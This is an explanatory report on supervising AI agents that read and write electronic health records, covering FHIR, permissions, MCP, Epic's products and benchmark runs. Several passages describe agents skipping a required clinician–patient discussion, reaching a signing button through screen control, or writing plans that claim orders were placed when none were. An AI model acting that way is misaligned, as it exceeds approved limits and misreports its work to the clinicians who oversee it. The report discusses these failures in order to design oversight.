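# How clinicians supervise AI agents that work in electronic health records

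## What makes a clinical AI agent different from a chatbot?

A clinical AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it use tools to pursue a goal over several steps, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. With access to a patient's health record, an agent can look up test results, calculate a risk, prepare a prescription and set a reminder for a follow-up test. Clinicians (physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other licensed staff) supervise this work but do not see most of it.

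A language model is a program that writes text using patterns it learned from a very large body of text. On its own, it cannot open a chart or send a prescription. Everything an agent does beyond writing depends on the software around the model and the systems that software can access.

### The record and the working day

The main such system in health care is the electronic health record (EHR), which *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, a US government page, describes as a digital version of the patient's paper chart. It holds diagnoses, laboratory results, medications and physicians' notes, often going back years. Clinicians also use it to place orders, which are instructions for a patient's care. *Computerized Provider Order Entry*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists medications, laboratory tests, admissions, imaging, referrals and procedures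 among the things clinicians order electronically. A pended order is saved in the record but has no effect until a clinician signs it.

This work fills much of the day. *More Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Micek and colleagues, 2024) followed 141 primary care physicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system. In the year to March 2023, they spent an average of 391 minutes in the record for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, including work outside clinic hours. Notes took 128 minutes, the inbox 71, reviewing charts 63 and orders 62. Over the same eight clinic hours, each physician received about 12 messages with test results, 15 requests for medical advice and 14 messages about prescriptions, besides phone calls. *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* (Deeds, Hagan and colleagues, 2025) observed 23 clinicians at the Veterans Health Administration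 over shared screens in 2020 and 2021. Record work took up 35% of an in-person visit and 46% of a phone visit. Both studies describe practice before agents arrived, so they are most useful as a list of the work an agent might take on.

Clinicians do that work through screens, while other software accesses the record through an application programming interface (API). *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) defines an API as the rules that govern how programs communicate and exchange data. The usual standard for health records is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources).

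### One cholesterol result, handled twice

Suppose one of those dozen test results is an LDL cholesterol of 150 mg/dL in a 54-year-old woman with no history of heart disease. Her physician types, "Sort out this patient's abnormal cholesterol result."

A chatbot without access to the record answers in prose. It might explain that treatment depends on the patient's overall risk of heart attack and stroke, suggest changes in diet and exercise, and mention statins, the usual cholesterol-lowering drugs. Even if the answer is excellent, the physician still has to find the patient's blood pressure, calculate the risk, write the prescription and remember the repeat test.

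An agent with the right tools might proceed as follows.

1. It searches the record for her age, earlier cholesterol results, blood pressure, kidney function, smoking history, diagnoses and current medicines.
2. It sends the relevant values to a risk calculator. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a summary of the US guideline of March 2026, names the PREVENT equations as the method for adults aged 30 to 79. Say the result is a 6% risk over ten years.
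3. It compares that figure with the guideline. A risk from 5% to just under 10% counts as intermediate, and clinicians should consider LDL-lowering treatment after a discussion with the patient. The treatment goal for this band, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026), is an LDL below 100 mg/dL.
4. It prepares a statin prescription as a pended order and drafts a message inviting the patient to talk it over.
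5. It creates a task for a repeat cholesterol test, which PCMedProject's *New Lipid Guidelines* places 4 to 12 weeks after the start of treatment.
6. It writes the physician a short summary.

The third step requires a discussion between clinician and patient, and software cannot meet that requirement by searching more thoroughly. An agent with permission to send prescriptions could skip the discussion and still produce a plausible summary.

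The first step matters just as much and is much harder to see. For adults aged 40 to 75 with diabetes, the guideline recommends treatment whatever the LDL level. If the agent's search misses a diabetes diagnosis, the omission affects both the risk calculation, which takes diabetes as an input, and the choice of rule. Such misses can easily happen. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents in a simulated hospital record, includes one run in which the agent's first search of the problem list returned 20 conditions and a wider search later returned 47. If the agent had stopped after the first search, its summary could have read just as smoothly.

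### The parts of an agent and the loop that joins them

Terminology varies between authors, but the parts in the table below follow the glossary for clinicians in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* (Kantor, 2026).

| Part | What it is | In the cholesterol case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The neural network that reads the text so far and produces the next piece, including requests for tools | Picks the risk calculator as the next step |
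| Harness | The software that runs the model, passes on its requests, holds permissions and memory, and keeps logs | Sends the search to the EHR and returns the result |
| Tools | Other programs the agent can use | Record search, risk calculator, order entry |
| Memory | Information that carries over between steps or between runs | The blood pressure it found two steps earlier |
| Instructions | Text, written in advance, that steers the agent's behaviour | "Leave all prescriptions for signature" |
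| Subagents (in some systems) | Further agents that handle part of the task | One that reads old notes for statin side effects |

The most important distinction for a supervisor to understand is between the model and the harness. Ahn (2026) explains in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* that the model in many of these systems carries out no action itself. It produces a tool call, a structured request such as "search this patient's laboratory results". The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

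An agent repeats this exchange in a cycle called the agent loop. The agent reads the current state, chooses a next step, carries it out, reads the result, and then continues or stops. Liu and colleagues built a harness of about 300 lines of code that does little more than run this loop. It stops when the model replies without requesting a tool, when the run reaches 100 steps, or when the agent gets stuck repeating itself. Their tasks, adapted from real specialist consultations, required 27 tool calls on average.

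Liu and colleagues gave each agent 14 tools. Nine only searched the record, which is a read action because it changes nothing. Four performed write actions, which change the record, by creating medication orders, requests for tests or referrals, appointments and messages. The last tool saved files. The agents also received six short guidelines, one of which told them to use the creation tools to place orders. None told them to ask a clinician first, which is reasonable on a test server with no real patients. Leaving a signing tool out of the harness removes that means of signing. This is a more reliable control than telling the agent to wait for a signature, because the model may not follow the instruction.

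Kantor points out that when a main agent delegates to subagents, the clinically relevant "agent" may be the whole arrangement. To understand what the system may do, a physician has to know what the subagents can reach as well as what the main agent may do.

### Alerts, fixed automation and the edge of the term

For decades, hospitals have had software that flags problems with orders. A conventional alert follows a rule, such as showing a warning when a new prescription interacts with a current medicine. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) describes these systems as using preset rules and thresholds with little awareness of context, which contributes to alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings because so many are irrelevant. AHRQ's patient-safety primer on electronic ordering cites usability tests in which systems with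 decision support still let unsafe orders through and clinicians could easily bypass the safety steps.

Thongprayoon and colleagues argue that tools can add to the workload they are meant to reduce if they leave the clinician to interpret the output, work out the next step and carry it out. They say agents close the gap between recognising a risk and acting on it, but their article is a conceptual roadmap. Supervising an agent also takes time, so whether it saves any overall depends on how much of its work someone has to check.

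Fixed automation can already act without a person at each step, for example by sending the same letter to every patient whose LDL cholesterol is above some threshold. Its designers chose the steps in advance, so a hospital can test every branch before switching it on. An agent chooses its steps as it works, based on what it finds, so it may take quite different steps for two patients with the same cholesterol result.

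Researchers disagree about how much of this a system must do to count as an agent. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, accepted any system with at least one of four properties: steps that influence later steps, calls to outside tools, memory across steps, or coordination among several modules. They excluded single-turn question answering. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, sets a stricter test. The system must pursue an explicit goal, keep track of context, evaluate what it observes and adapt its next actions; using tools or a multi-step pipeline is not enough. The stricter test is more useful for supervision because it identifies systems whose next step nobody has fixed beforehand. Even so, we can infer little about a system's risk from the label "agent". Ahn would grade systems by the actions they can take, and an agent that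 chooses among approved calculators poses very different risks from one that writes orders or messages patients.

### From checking an answer to governing a workflow

Users supervise a chatbot by reading its replies and looking for mistakes. Kantor argues that this no longer works with agents, because an agent's output may rest on dozens, hundreds or thousands of separate model runs whose content the user often never sees. The supervisor is left "trying to govern a workflow", sometimes after the product is finished.

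The workload of an ordinary clinic day supports Kantor's point about unseen steps. If each of the day's dozen test results set off 27 tool calls, a physician would have more than 300 steps to read before turning to any other message. A cholesterol result should need fewer calls than a specialist consultation, but even a third as many would leave more than 100 steps to read.

Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026) take a similar position in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, written for the EHR Association, a trade group of software makers, and the physician committee of HIMSS, a health-technology society. They write that health care must govern "the pathway an AI system takes, not just the answer it gives". In their example of a colonoscopy referral, a writing assistant drafts a scheduling message, while an agent could identify the patient, make contact, offer appointment times, book one and send the preparation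 instructions, with no person involved unless it flags a problem. The booking could be wrong for that patient even if every message were well written.

The "not just" improves on Kantor's formulation because supervision includes inspecting the answer as well as governing the workflow. The physician in the cholesterol case still has to read the prescription and check for a wrong dose before signing it.

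They differ more seriously over whether anyone can retrace an agent's steps. Kantor argues that an error can spread through so many queries, documents and orders that even the most responsible user could not reconstruct it. Roberts and Kowalczyk make reconstruction the basis of supervision. They argue that an agent works faster than anyone can watch, so "the record itself becomes the supervision mechanism". Neither article tests its claim. The harness in *PhysicianBench* logged every model response, tool call and result, so keeping a full record of a single agent's run looks technically feasible. A log does not solve the harder problem of finding the one search that went wrong in the time between two appointments.

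### What the clinician has to do

Before the agent runs, someone has to decide what it may do. Ahn describes a user who defines the goal, sets constraints and approves or rejects actions. For the cholesterol result, a physician might let the agent read the chart, calculate the risk, prepare a prescription for signature and create the follow-up task, but still sign the prescription and handle the message to the patient personally. A health system could instead let the agent send routine messages within preset limits and have staff review them afterwards. In either case, someone has to know which write actions the agent can complete without approval.

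While the agent runs, the physician should focus on the few results that determine what happens next. Here, those are the risk estimate, the values used to calculate it, and the lists of diagnoses and medicines. A physician who sees "6%, no diabetes recorded" beside the pended order can catch a missing diagnosis in seconds. If the physician sees only a fluent recommendation, there is little information to reveal the omission, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes it even easier to miss.

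The agent should stop and escalate, which means handing the decision to a named clinician, when the calculation behind its plan doesn't apply to the patient. The PREVENT equations cover ages 30 to 79, and the guideline uses them for people who have not yet developed cardiovascular disease. That excludes an 84-year-old, or a patient whose old notes mention a heart attack. If the agent carries on in such a case, the clinician needs to notice and step in.

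After the agent finishes, clinicians have to check the record itself as well as the agent's account of it. In the *PhysicianBench* run with the 47 conditions, the agent's written plan for a 69-year-old woman with an adrenal disorder included an urgent cardiology referral, but the agent never created the order. A physician who read only the plan would reasonably have assumed that the referral had been ordered.

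## How does an agent turn a clinical request into steps in the record?

In the *PhysicianBench* run with the missing cardiology referral, the agent wrote the referral into a text file but never sent the separate request to the record's server that would have put it in the record. An agent can affect a record only through such requests, so a supervisor needs to know how the agent chooses them, what the server returns and which requests change the record.

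### The loop in formal terms

Liu and colleagues describe each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making decisions step by step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent sees only part of the state. The model has seven components, (S, A, T, O, Ω, I, C).

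| Symbol | Name | Meaning in *PhysicianBench* |
|---|---|---|
| S | State space | Everything the record and the agent's file folder could contain |
| A | Action space | Calls to the 14 tools |
| T | Transition function | The rule for how a call changes the record |
| O | Observation space | Everything that can come back: search results, confirmations, file contents |
| Ω | Observation function | The rule for which part of the record the agent sees |
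| I | Instruction | The request, with the agent's role, the patient's identifier, the date and the expected documents |
| C | Checkpoints | The criteria for grading the run |

At turn t, the agent chooses a tool call aₜ based on the instruction I and its earlier observations, o₁ to oₜ₋₁. The record's next state is sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), which differs from sₜ only if the call is a write action, such as creating an order. The agent also receives a new observation, oₜ. The cycle repeats until the agent gives a final answer or reaches the step limit.

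The observation function matters most for supervision, because the agent has only the instruction and the information it retrieves. Its tools limit what it can retrieve. FHIR has a resource type for allergies, but none of the nine search tools in *PhysicianBench* covers it, so an agent there can find an allergy only indirectly, for example through the problem list. In the adrenal case, that list included an allergy to NSAIDs, a common group of painkillers.

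Each search can leave out more of the record. In the adrenal run, the first search of the problem list was incomplete because the agent had asked for at most 20 conditions. The agent also asked for up to 50 laboratory results and received exactly 50, so there may well have been more. The harness also cuts off any result after 10,000 characters and adds a hint to narrow the search. The model may not act on that hint, and a clinician who reads only the final summary won't see it.

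When a call fails, the harness gives the model the error message so that it can try again. The harness ends the run after five identical errors in a row, five identical calls with identical results, or 15 steps without a new call. These limits catch an agent that is stuck, but not one that reaches a wrong answer without getting stuck.

The formal model is simpler than a hospital in two ways. First, in the model, only the agent changes the record, and the same call in the same state always has the same effect. In a working hospital, colleagues add results and change prescriptions while the agent runs, so a medication list it read at step 3 may be out of date by step 30. Second, Liu and colleagues wrote checkpoints for every task, but for a real patient the clinician has to judge the run without such a list.

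### How the agent plans and revises

*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) defines planning as breaking a clinical goal into steps that the agent can carry out. In a hypothetical example, an agent given the goal "optimize anticoagulation for this patient" retrieves guidelines, assesses bleeding risk, checks for drug interactions and recommends monitoring. Some planners also prepare a separate course of action for each of several possible outcomes, such as normal or impaired kidney function.

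The *PhysicianBench* harness has no separate planner, so the model can revise its plan after every result. In the adrenal run, the agent began with six broad searches for the patient's details, diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results, vital signs and social history. It then looked up individual tests, such as cortisol and sodium. After several searches for specific diagnoses found nothing, it turned to the clinical notes and found a telephone note that described her condition as secondary adrenal insufficiency, diagnosed in 2019.

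That revision was sensible and produced the right fact, but the agent still wrote a plan for primary adrenal insufficiency, a different condition with different treatment. The loop gives the model observations but does not ensure that the model uses them correctly.

People often do part of the planning before the agent starts. The instruction in the adrenal case divided the work into reviewing the history, assessing the current dose and writing a management plan. A physician who types "sort this out" leaves the model to divide the work and decide where the task ends. Dinc and Ardic warn that a plan should not go beyond the agent's agreed scope without a clinician's explicit approval.

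The practice of alternating reasoning with tool calls goes back to ReAct (2022). *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lists ReAct among the general frameworks that preceded today's medical agents. EHRAgent (2024) applied tool use to health records by having a model write code that turned clinical questions into database queries. Liu and colleagues note, however, that EHRAgent depended on each site's own database layout.

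### Subagents, memory and retrieved documents

An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to subagents. Oracle's *Agent Builder* describes the same pattern for business software in general, with a manager agent that delegates to specialists. Each subagent runs its own loop and returns an answer.

Having subagents read documents can keep long texts out of the orchestrator's working text, but the orchestrator may then see only part of what a subagent saw, which may itself be only part of the record. Suppose a subagent reads four of a patient's 12 documents and reports, "No statin side effects found." If the orchestrator receives only that sentence, it cannot tell that eight documents remain unread. The physician cannot tell either, unless the log includes the subagent's own calls.

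Within a single run, the text that the harness passes to the model can serve as the agent's memory. Longer-term memory needs separate storage. Dinc and Ardic mention structured databases and vector-based retrieval, in which software represents passages as lists of numbers and finds the passages closest in meaning to a query. An agent could use such a store to recall that a patient stopped a medicine last year because of side effects. The store could also return a dose that a colleague has since changed, so the agent should check the record again for anything that may have changed.

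An agent can also retrieve general documents about care, such as a guideline or a hospital's own protocol. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026), organisations will be able to give agents local policies and knowledge bases in Agent Factory, a platform from the EHR maker Epic. The agent then doesn't have to rely only on what its model learned in training. But if the hospital's knowledge base still contains the cholesterol guideline that the March 2026 version replaced, the agent may follow the old rule and cite a real hospital document in support.

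### How FHIR divides up the record

FHIR divides the record into units called resources, each with a defined type. Four types cover much of the work in this report's examples:

- An Observation holds a measurement or finding, such as an LDL cholesterol result, a blood pressure reading or smoking status.
- A Condition holds a diagnosis or another entry on the problem list.
- A MedicationRequest holds an order for a medicine, with the dose and frequency.
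- A ServiceRequest holds a request for a test, procedure or referral.

Software works with these resources through web requests. A GET request retrieves data. For example, `GET Observation?patient=123&code=2951-2` retrieves patient 123's sodium results, which the server returns in a structured list called a bundle. A POST request creates a resource, so `POST MedicationRequest`, with the drug and dose attached, adds a medication order. In *PhysicianBench*, the search tools send GET requests and the creation tools send POST requests.

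FHIR lets software mark a MedicationRequest as a draft or as active, so the same type of POST request can either prepare an order or place one, depending on the status field and how the EHR treats it. A supervisor who sees "MedicationRequest created" in a log can't tell from that entry alone whether a clinician still has to sign.

The number 2951-2 comes from LOINC, a standard set of codes for laboratory tests and other observations. Searching by code is precise but easy to get wrong. The adrenal patient's problem list contained the diagnosis codes E27.40 and E03.9. When the agent later searched for E27.4 and E03, the shorter codes for the groups these diagnoses belong to, it got no results. An agent that had started with those searches could have concluded that the patient had neither an adrenal nor a thyroid disorder.

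Lee, Bach and colleagues (2026) stress in *FHIR-AgentBench* that FHIR requires agents to navigate a complex set of linked resources. A question that sounds simple to a physician, such as "Has this man ever taken a statin?", might require an agent to search both medication orders and clinical notes, because the orders could omit a statin he has taken.

### How an agent gets permission

An EHR should check that a program is authorised before answering its GET request. The usual way to control access is SMART on FHIR, which uses OAuth, a common web standard for giving software limited access to an account. HL7, the organisation that publishes FHIR, also publishes the guide to it, *SMART App Launch*. The software requests permissions, called scopes, and the server decides which to grant.

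Each scope specifies a level of access, a resource type and a set of actions. The letters c, r, u, d and s stand for create, read, update, delete and search. The scope `patient/Observation.rs` allows an app to read and search one patient's Observations. Scopes that start with `user/` cover whatever the current user can access, and those that start with `system/` are for software that works without a user.

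HL7 describes two ways to authorise software. A physician can launch an app from an open chart; the EHR can then pass on the selected patient, and the physician's own permissions limit what the app can do. A backend service connects with no user directly involved, under permissions that the organisation has set. An agent that works through test results overnight would probably run as a backend service, so no clinician would have started the run and no clinician's permissions would limit it. Epic's *Developer Resources* offers a way to test apps that users launch from Epic through SMART on FHIR.

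Under the guide, permission to write does not include permission to read, so software could add an Observation without being able to check the existing ones. A scope can also be wider than its purpose, because permission to add blood pressure readings allows an app to add other Observations too. If an organisation grants access to all resource types, the grant also covers types that the server starts to offer later.

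The most troubling detail is that when permissions restrict a search, the server may leave out some results and still report success. Even a careful agent, which could respond to a refusal, might receive six of a patient's eight diagnoses with no error message to show that two are missing.

### MCP and screen control

An agent's software can send FHIR requests directly, as the *PhysicianBench* harness does. It can also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardises how an application finds and uses tools. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. MCP can sit on top of FHIR or any other interface.

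Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how an agent's software finds and calls tools. The software sends a `tools/list` message to a server, which returns each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The model chooses a tool, and the software sends a `tools/call` message with the inputs filled in. A hospital's server might offer a tool named `prepare_prescription` and turn each call into a FHIR MedicationRequest.

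The specification says that a human "should" always be able to deny tool calls, and it recommends confirmation prompts. It does not require any particular way of involving the user, so an agent that asks a physician to confirm every order and one that asks nobody could both follow the protocol. A server can also pause a call to request more information, which gives a hospital another point at which to ask the clinician a question.

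Tools can also carry labels, such as the Model Context Protocol annotations that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. An application could use these labels to decide when to show a prompt. The specification requires applications to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a mislabelled tool could otherwise run without a prompt.

Since the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, no session connects a request to earlier ones (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server needs to link requests, it can return an identifier that the model has to include in later calls. If an agent has two draft prescriptions open for the same patient and uses the wrong identifier, it may edit the wrong draft. A permission check would not catch this error if the physician has the right to edit both.

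The third route is screen control, in which software operates the EHR's ordinary user interface. In a typical design, the model receives an image of the screen and chooses a click or some text to type. The harness performs that action and returns a new image. The loop is the same as before, but each action is much smaller.

| | FHIR interface | MCP | Screen control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sends | A request to search for or create a resource | A call to a named tool | Clicks and typing |
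| What it receives | Structured data | The tool's result | A new view of the screen |
| What limits it | The functions the EHR offers and the permissions it grants | The server's tools and the interface beneath them | What the logged-in account can do on screen |
| What a basic log shows | "Create MedicationRequest" | "Call prepare_prescription" | "Click", with a screen image if the system saves one |

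A physician sitting beside the computer can probably follow an agent most easily when it controls the screen, because the screens are familiar. Afterwards, a FHIR or MCP log is easier to review than a list of clicks, because the log can name each action along with the drug and dose.

### Epic's plans for 2027

Epic plans to support MCP in both directions. Its outgoing connections, called Connectors, will let agents inside Epic use other companies' software. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reported in October that they would serve Epic's own AI tools (Emmie, Art and Penny) and agents that customers build in Agent Factory. Landi describes a launch, but Epic uses the future tense, writing that the Connectors "will let Epic find information and complete tasks in other apps".

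Incoming connections would let outside agents work in Epic. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports that Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with outside developers, announced them on November 18. Papajani said Epic would build them "at the same time" as the outgoing connections, but did not give a release month or say which functions outside agents could use. Those functions will determine how much supervision the connections need, because an agent that can create orders poses a different problem from one that only searches the record.

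At the same event Brendan Keeler, who works on data exchange at the consultancy HTD Health, objected that "MCP is just an API". Adding MCP to an EHR that has no function for cancelling a referral will not create one. Keeler added that software that operates the user interface can sometimes reach more of a workflow, so developers have a reason to use it when a function is missing. Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, replied that direct connections can be faster and cheaper to run than software that navigates screens, and are generally preferable where available.

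Keeler is right about what an agent can do through MCP. The protocol still makes it easier for developers to connect one, because an agent can discover a server's tools without custom code for each. Hospitals could therefore see more agents from more companies connecting through the same protocol. If a supported interface lacks a function that staff need, a developer may turn to screen control, where an agent with a physician's login might be able to reach the signing button.

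### A statin order from request to note

On the benchmark's website, Liu and colleagues outline a run for a 72-year-old man. The agent retrieves his lipid panel (cholesterol and related blood tests) and his coronary calcium score, a CT measure of calcified plaque in the heart's arteries. It estimates his ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, which includes heart attacks and strokes, at 18%, then orders a high-intensity statin. His record contains 47 Observations, seven medication entries, eight Conditions, 12 documents, three ServiceRequests and five Procedures.

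The table below fills in this outline. The patient's age and sex, the 18% risk, the choice of a high-intensity statin and the number of entries come from the website. The rest is illustrative, including the order of the steps, the calls, the test values, the clinical findings, the drug name and dose, and the note. The request might read, "Review this patient's lipid panel and calcium score, estimate his ten-year risk, order treatment if appropriate and write a note."

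| Step | Simplified call | Result | Where a clinician could see or stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `GET Patient?identifier=EXAMPLE` | Man, aged 72 | Check the patient's identity; correct the request or cancel |
| 2 | `GET Observation?patient=P1&code=lipid-panel` | LDL 148 mg/dL, HDL 46 mg/dL | Check the values and their dates; stop if they are old |
| 3 | `GET DocumentReference?patient=P1&type=CT-report` | Calcium score 240 | Open the original report; stop if it belongs to another scan |
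| 4 | `GET Condition?patient=P1` | Eight conditions; no heart attack, stroke or diabetes | Compare the list with the patient's known history; stop if a diagnosis is missing |
| 5 | `GET MedicationRequest?patient=P1` | Seven entries; no statin | Check for missing medicines; ask for a wider search |
| 6 | No call: the model estimates the risk | 18% over ten years | Check the inputs and equation, if the agent shows them; stop before the order |
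| 7 | `POST MedicationRequest` with atorvastatin, 40 mg, once daily | Order created | Review the call before the harness sends it; reject or change it |
| 8 | `write_file` with the text of the note | Note saved | Compare the note with the order; correct either one |
| 9 | No call: the agent gives its final answer | "Statin ordered and note saved" | Check the record before accepting the answer |

These points of control exist only if the system provides them. *PhysicianBench* has no clinician in the loop, so its harness would go straight from step 6 to step 7.

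The first five steps change nothing in the record, but the later steps depend on them. At step 2, a request for all 47 Observations could easily exceed the harness's 10,000-character limit, which allows only about 210 characters for each. Searching for the lipid panel alone avoids the problem if the laboratory used the expected code. At step 3, the agent opens only one kind of document. If an old clinic note mentions severe muscle pain on a statin, no step in the table would find it.

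Step 6 is the hardest to inspect. None of the 14 tools is a risk calculator, so the model has to estimate the risk itself. The log would show the searches before the estimate and the order after it, but no calculation that a physician could rerun. If the model gave only "18%", the physician also couldn't tell which equation it used. If a hospital provided a calculator as a tool, the log would record the inputs and the result.

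Step 7 is the first step that changes the record, so the best time to stop the run is just before it. The harness could hold the call and show the physician the drug, dose and reason. With MCP, the application could show a confirmation prompt before it sends the `tools/call` message. With screen control, the agent might search for atorvastatin, choose 40 mg and fill in the frequency before it reaches the button that signs the order. The physician would have to step in before the agent clicks that button.

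After step 7, stopping the agent does not cancel the statin order. The *PhysicianBench* tools can create an order but cannot change or delete one. If the agent found the note about muscle pain while writing its summary at step 8, it could only describe the problem in its own note or send a message, and a person would have to cancel the statin. If the physician cancels it without opening the agent's file, the agent's note will still record that treatment has started.

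## What are agents allowed to do in hospitals and clinics today?

Most clinical agents in use in late 2026 read the chart and write a draft, and a clinician decides whether to use it. They do not place orders themselves. Agents do more on their own when handling phone calls, messages and appointments. Utah has gone furthest in letting agents act alone, with a pilot in which a company's agent may eventually renew prescriptions without a physician reviewing them first.

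| System | Status | Reads | Writes | Approval | Published measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art in Ergo Visit (Epic) | Live at Ochsner Health; small pilot elsewhere | Chart, outside records, conversation in the room | Draft notes and orders | Clinician reviews the drafts | Users' opinions |
| Ask Emmie (Epic) | Live at several health systems | Patient's record and questions | Answers to the patient | Answers reach the patient during the chat | Staff hours, message counts |
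| Agent Factory agents (Epic) | Early adopters | Notes, medicines, history | Summaries; some scheduling and patient messages | Pharmacists verify medication orders; unclear for messages | Staff hours |
| ChatGPT's Epic connection | Live for approved organisations | Records the user may open | Nothing in the record | No action to approve; user checks the sources | Physicians' safety ratings |
| Scout (Duke) | Pilot | Notes, results, uploaded documents | Answers with citations, in its own web application | User verifies the answer | Randomised trial, error checks |
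| Colonoscopy calls (UC San Diego) | Live since December 2025 | What the patient says | Phone calls to patients | Staff tested it before launch; the agent leads each call | Missed appointments, patient ratings |
| Doctronic renewals (Utah) | Pilot, still in its first phase in August 2026 | Prescription history, patient's answers | Prescription renewals | Physician reviews each one first, for now | Agreement with physicians |

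### Epic's Art, Emmie and Penny

Epic holds 43.7% of the acute-care EHR market (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*, 2026), so its decisions about what agents may do affect many patients. Its three named assistants are Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing staff.

More than 300 health organisations use Art's summaries of patients' charts. In Epic's survey, 68% of users said that summaries with notes from other organisations had shown them information they would otherwise have missed. That is a benefit, but the survey can't measure how often the summary and the user both missed a diagnosis.

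Ergo Visit, Epic's new tool for outpatient appointments, expands what Art can do. Epic reports that four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana began using it on August 3. Art summarises the chart before the visit, listens to the conversation, brings up relevant parts of the record and drafts the note. For a patient recovering from open-heart surgery, it also drafted orders for the ointments and medicines that the physician assistant had discussed. Hughes (2026) reports in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* that five more physicians were piloting the tool outside Ochsner. Epic's account includes early users' impressions but no error rate.

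Art drafts the note and the orders from the same conversation, so if it mishears a dose, the wrong figure may appear in both, and the match will look like confirmation to the clinician reviewing them. Oracle also makes clinicians who use its competing agent responsible for reviewing, editing and signing all documentation.

Emmie's permissions differ because it deals with patients directly. Its conversational version, Ask Emmie, answers health questions using the patient's record. Sutter Health was the first to go live with it, in March 2026. A clinician could hardly approve each reply while the patient waits, so most supervision has to happen before launch or after the chat.

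The results that Fierce Healthcare reports for Emmie measure workload, not how often its medical answers were right. Community Health Network saw 73% fewer billing-related messages to staff, but it had started only in July, a few weeks before the report. Ochsner saved more than 1,000 hours of call-centre time over ten months, or about 100 hours a month, which is less than one full-time job. Some of that saving must come from a function other than Ask Emmie, which was not yet live anywhere when the ten months began.

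Penny handles billing and payment, which MedCity News (2026) calls revenue cycle tasks. Forkast credits it with a 20% fall in coding denials, which are claims that insurers reject because of their codes.

### Agents that hospitals build themselves

Agent Factory lets a health system build its own agents inside Epic without writing code. Early adopters have it now, and Epic expects to make it widely available in 2027.

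Reports conflict on whether Advocate Health, the best-known adopter, has launched its autonomous agents. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) said in July that Advocate was live with "autonomous agents" for inpatient pharmacy and for preparing infusion charts. In August, Forkast reported that Advocate was still preparing to launch them. Epic's version is probably right, because HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) supports it and Forkast seems unreliable on such details. For example, Forkast credits Art with faster nursing documentation across 300 organisations, while Fierce Healthcare reports that the bedside nursing tool is in use at 11 health systems.

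An agent called "autonomous" may still leave the decision to a clinician. HLTH describes a pharmacy agent at Advocate that reviews a patient's history, medicines and progress notes and writes a summary to help a pharmacist verify a medication order. The pharmacist still makes the decision. Advocate's other agents automate parts of infusion scheduling and send patients messages before treatment. HLTH does not say who approves these actions, which affect patients.

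ECU Health, in North Carolina, uses one agent to summarise transfer requests for nurses and another to prepare case managers for discharge rounds. HLTH and Fierce Healthcare report that the transfer agent saves about 20 hours a week, while Epic attributes that saving to the discharge summaries. Either way, it is about half of one full-time job in a system with nine hospitals. HLTH also reports that the transfer agent has produced no hallucinations (invented statements) since deployment, but doesn't explain how anyone checked. When staff found the discharge summaries too long, ECU quickly changed the agent's instructions, and satisfaction improved.

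Epic's Connectors and its work on routine visits are still plans. Deans reports that developers will be able to distribute ready-made Connectors from March 2027. An agent that acts in another company's software may then be working without the hospital's usual signing step.

In October, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported that Epic was considering such agents to help health systems manage care and reduce appointment delays. Using agents for visits would be a much larger step than using them to draft notes. Two months earlier, at the event where Epic presented Ergo Visit, chief executive Judy Faulkner stressed the judgment, common sense and intuition that people contribute. TechTarget described the message as keeping humans in the loop when planning care.

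### ChatGPT and Scout as readers of the chart

OpenAI's connection between Epic and ChatGPT, announced on September 1, does not place orders, so clinicians have none to approve. They can use it to ask what has changed since a patient's last visit or which results need attention. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the connection is "currently read-only" and cannot update records, place orders or message patients. Each clinician signs in with a personal Epic account, and ChatGPT can open only the charts that account can open.

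OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, across 4,363 ratings and 27 clinical uses. About 39 ratings were therefore something other than safe. The announcement doesn't define "safe" or compare ChatGPT with clinicians who read the chart unaided. UCSF Health, a pilot partner, says it is still exploring the connection and validating it with frontline staff.

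Duke Health has published much stronger evidence for Scout, its own tool for searching patient records. Scout's orchestrator plans the search, sends subagents to find relevant laboratory results, medicines and passages in notes, and combines what they return into an answer. Each claim in the answer has a citation, and the user can open the cited passage.

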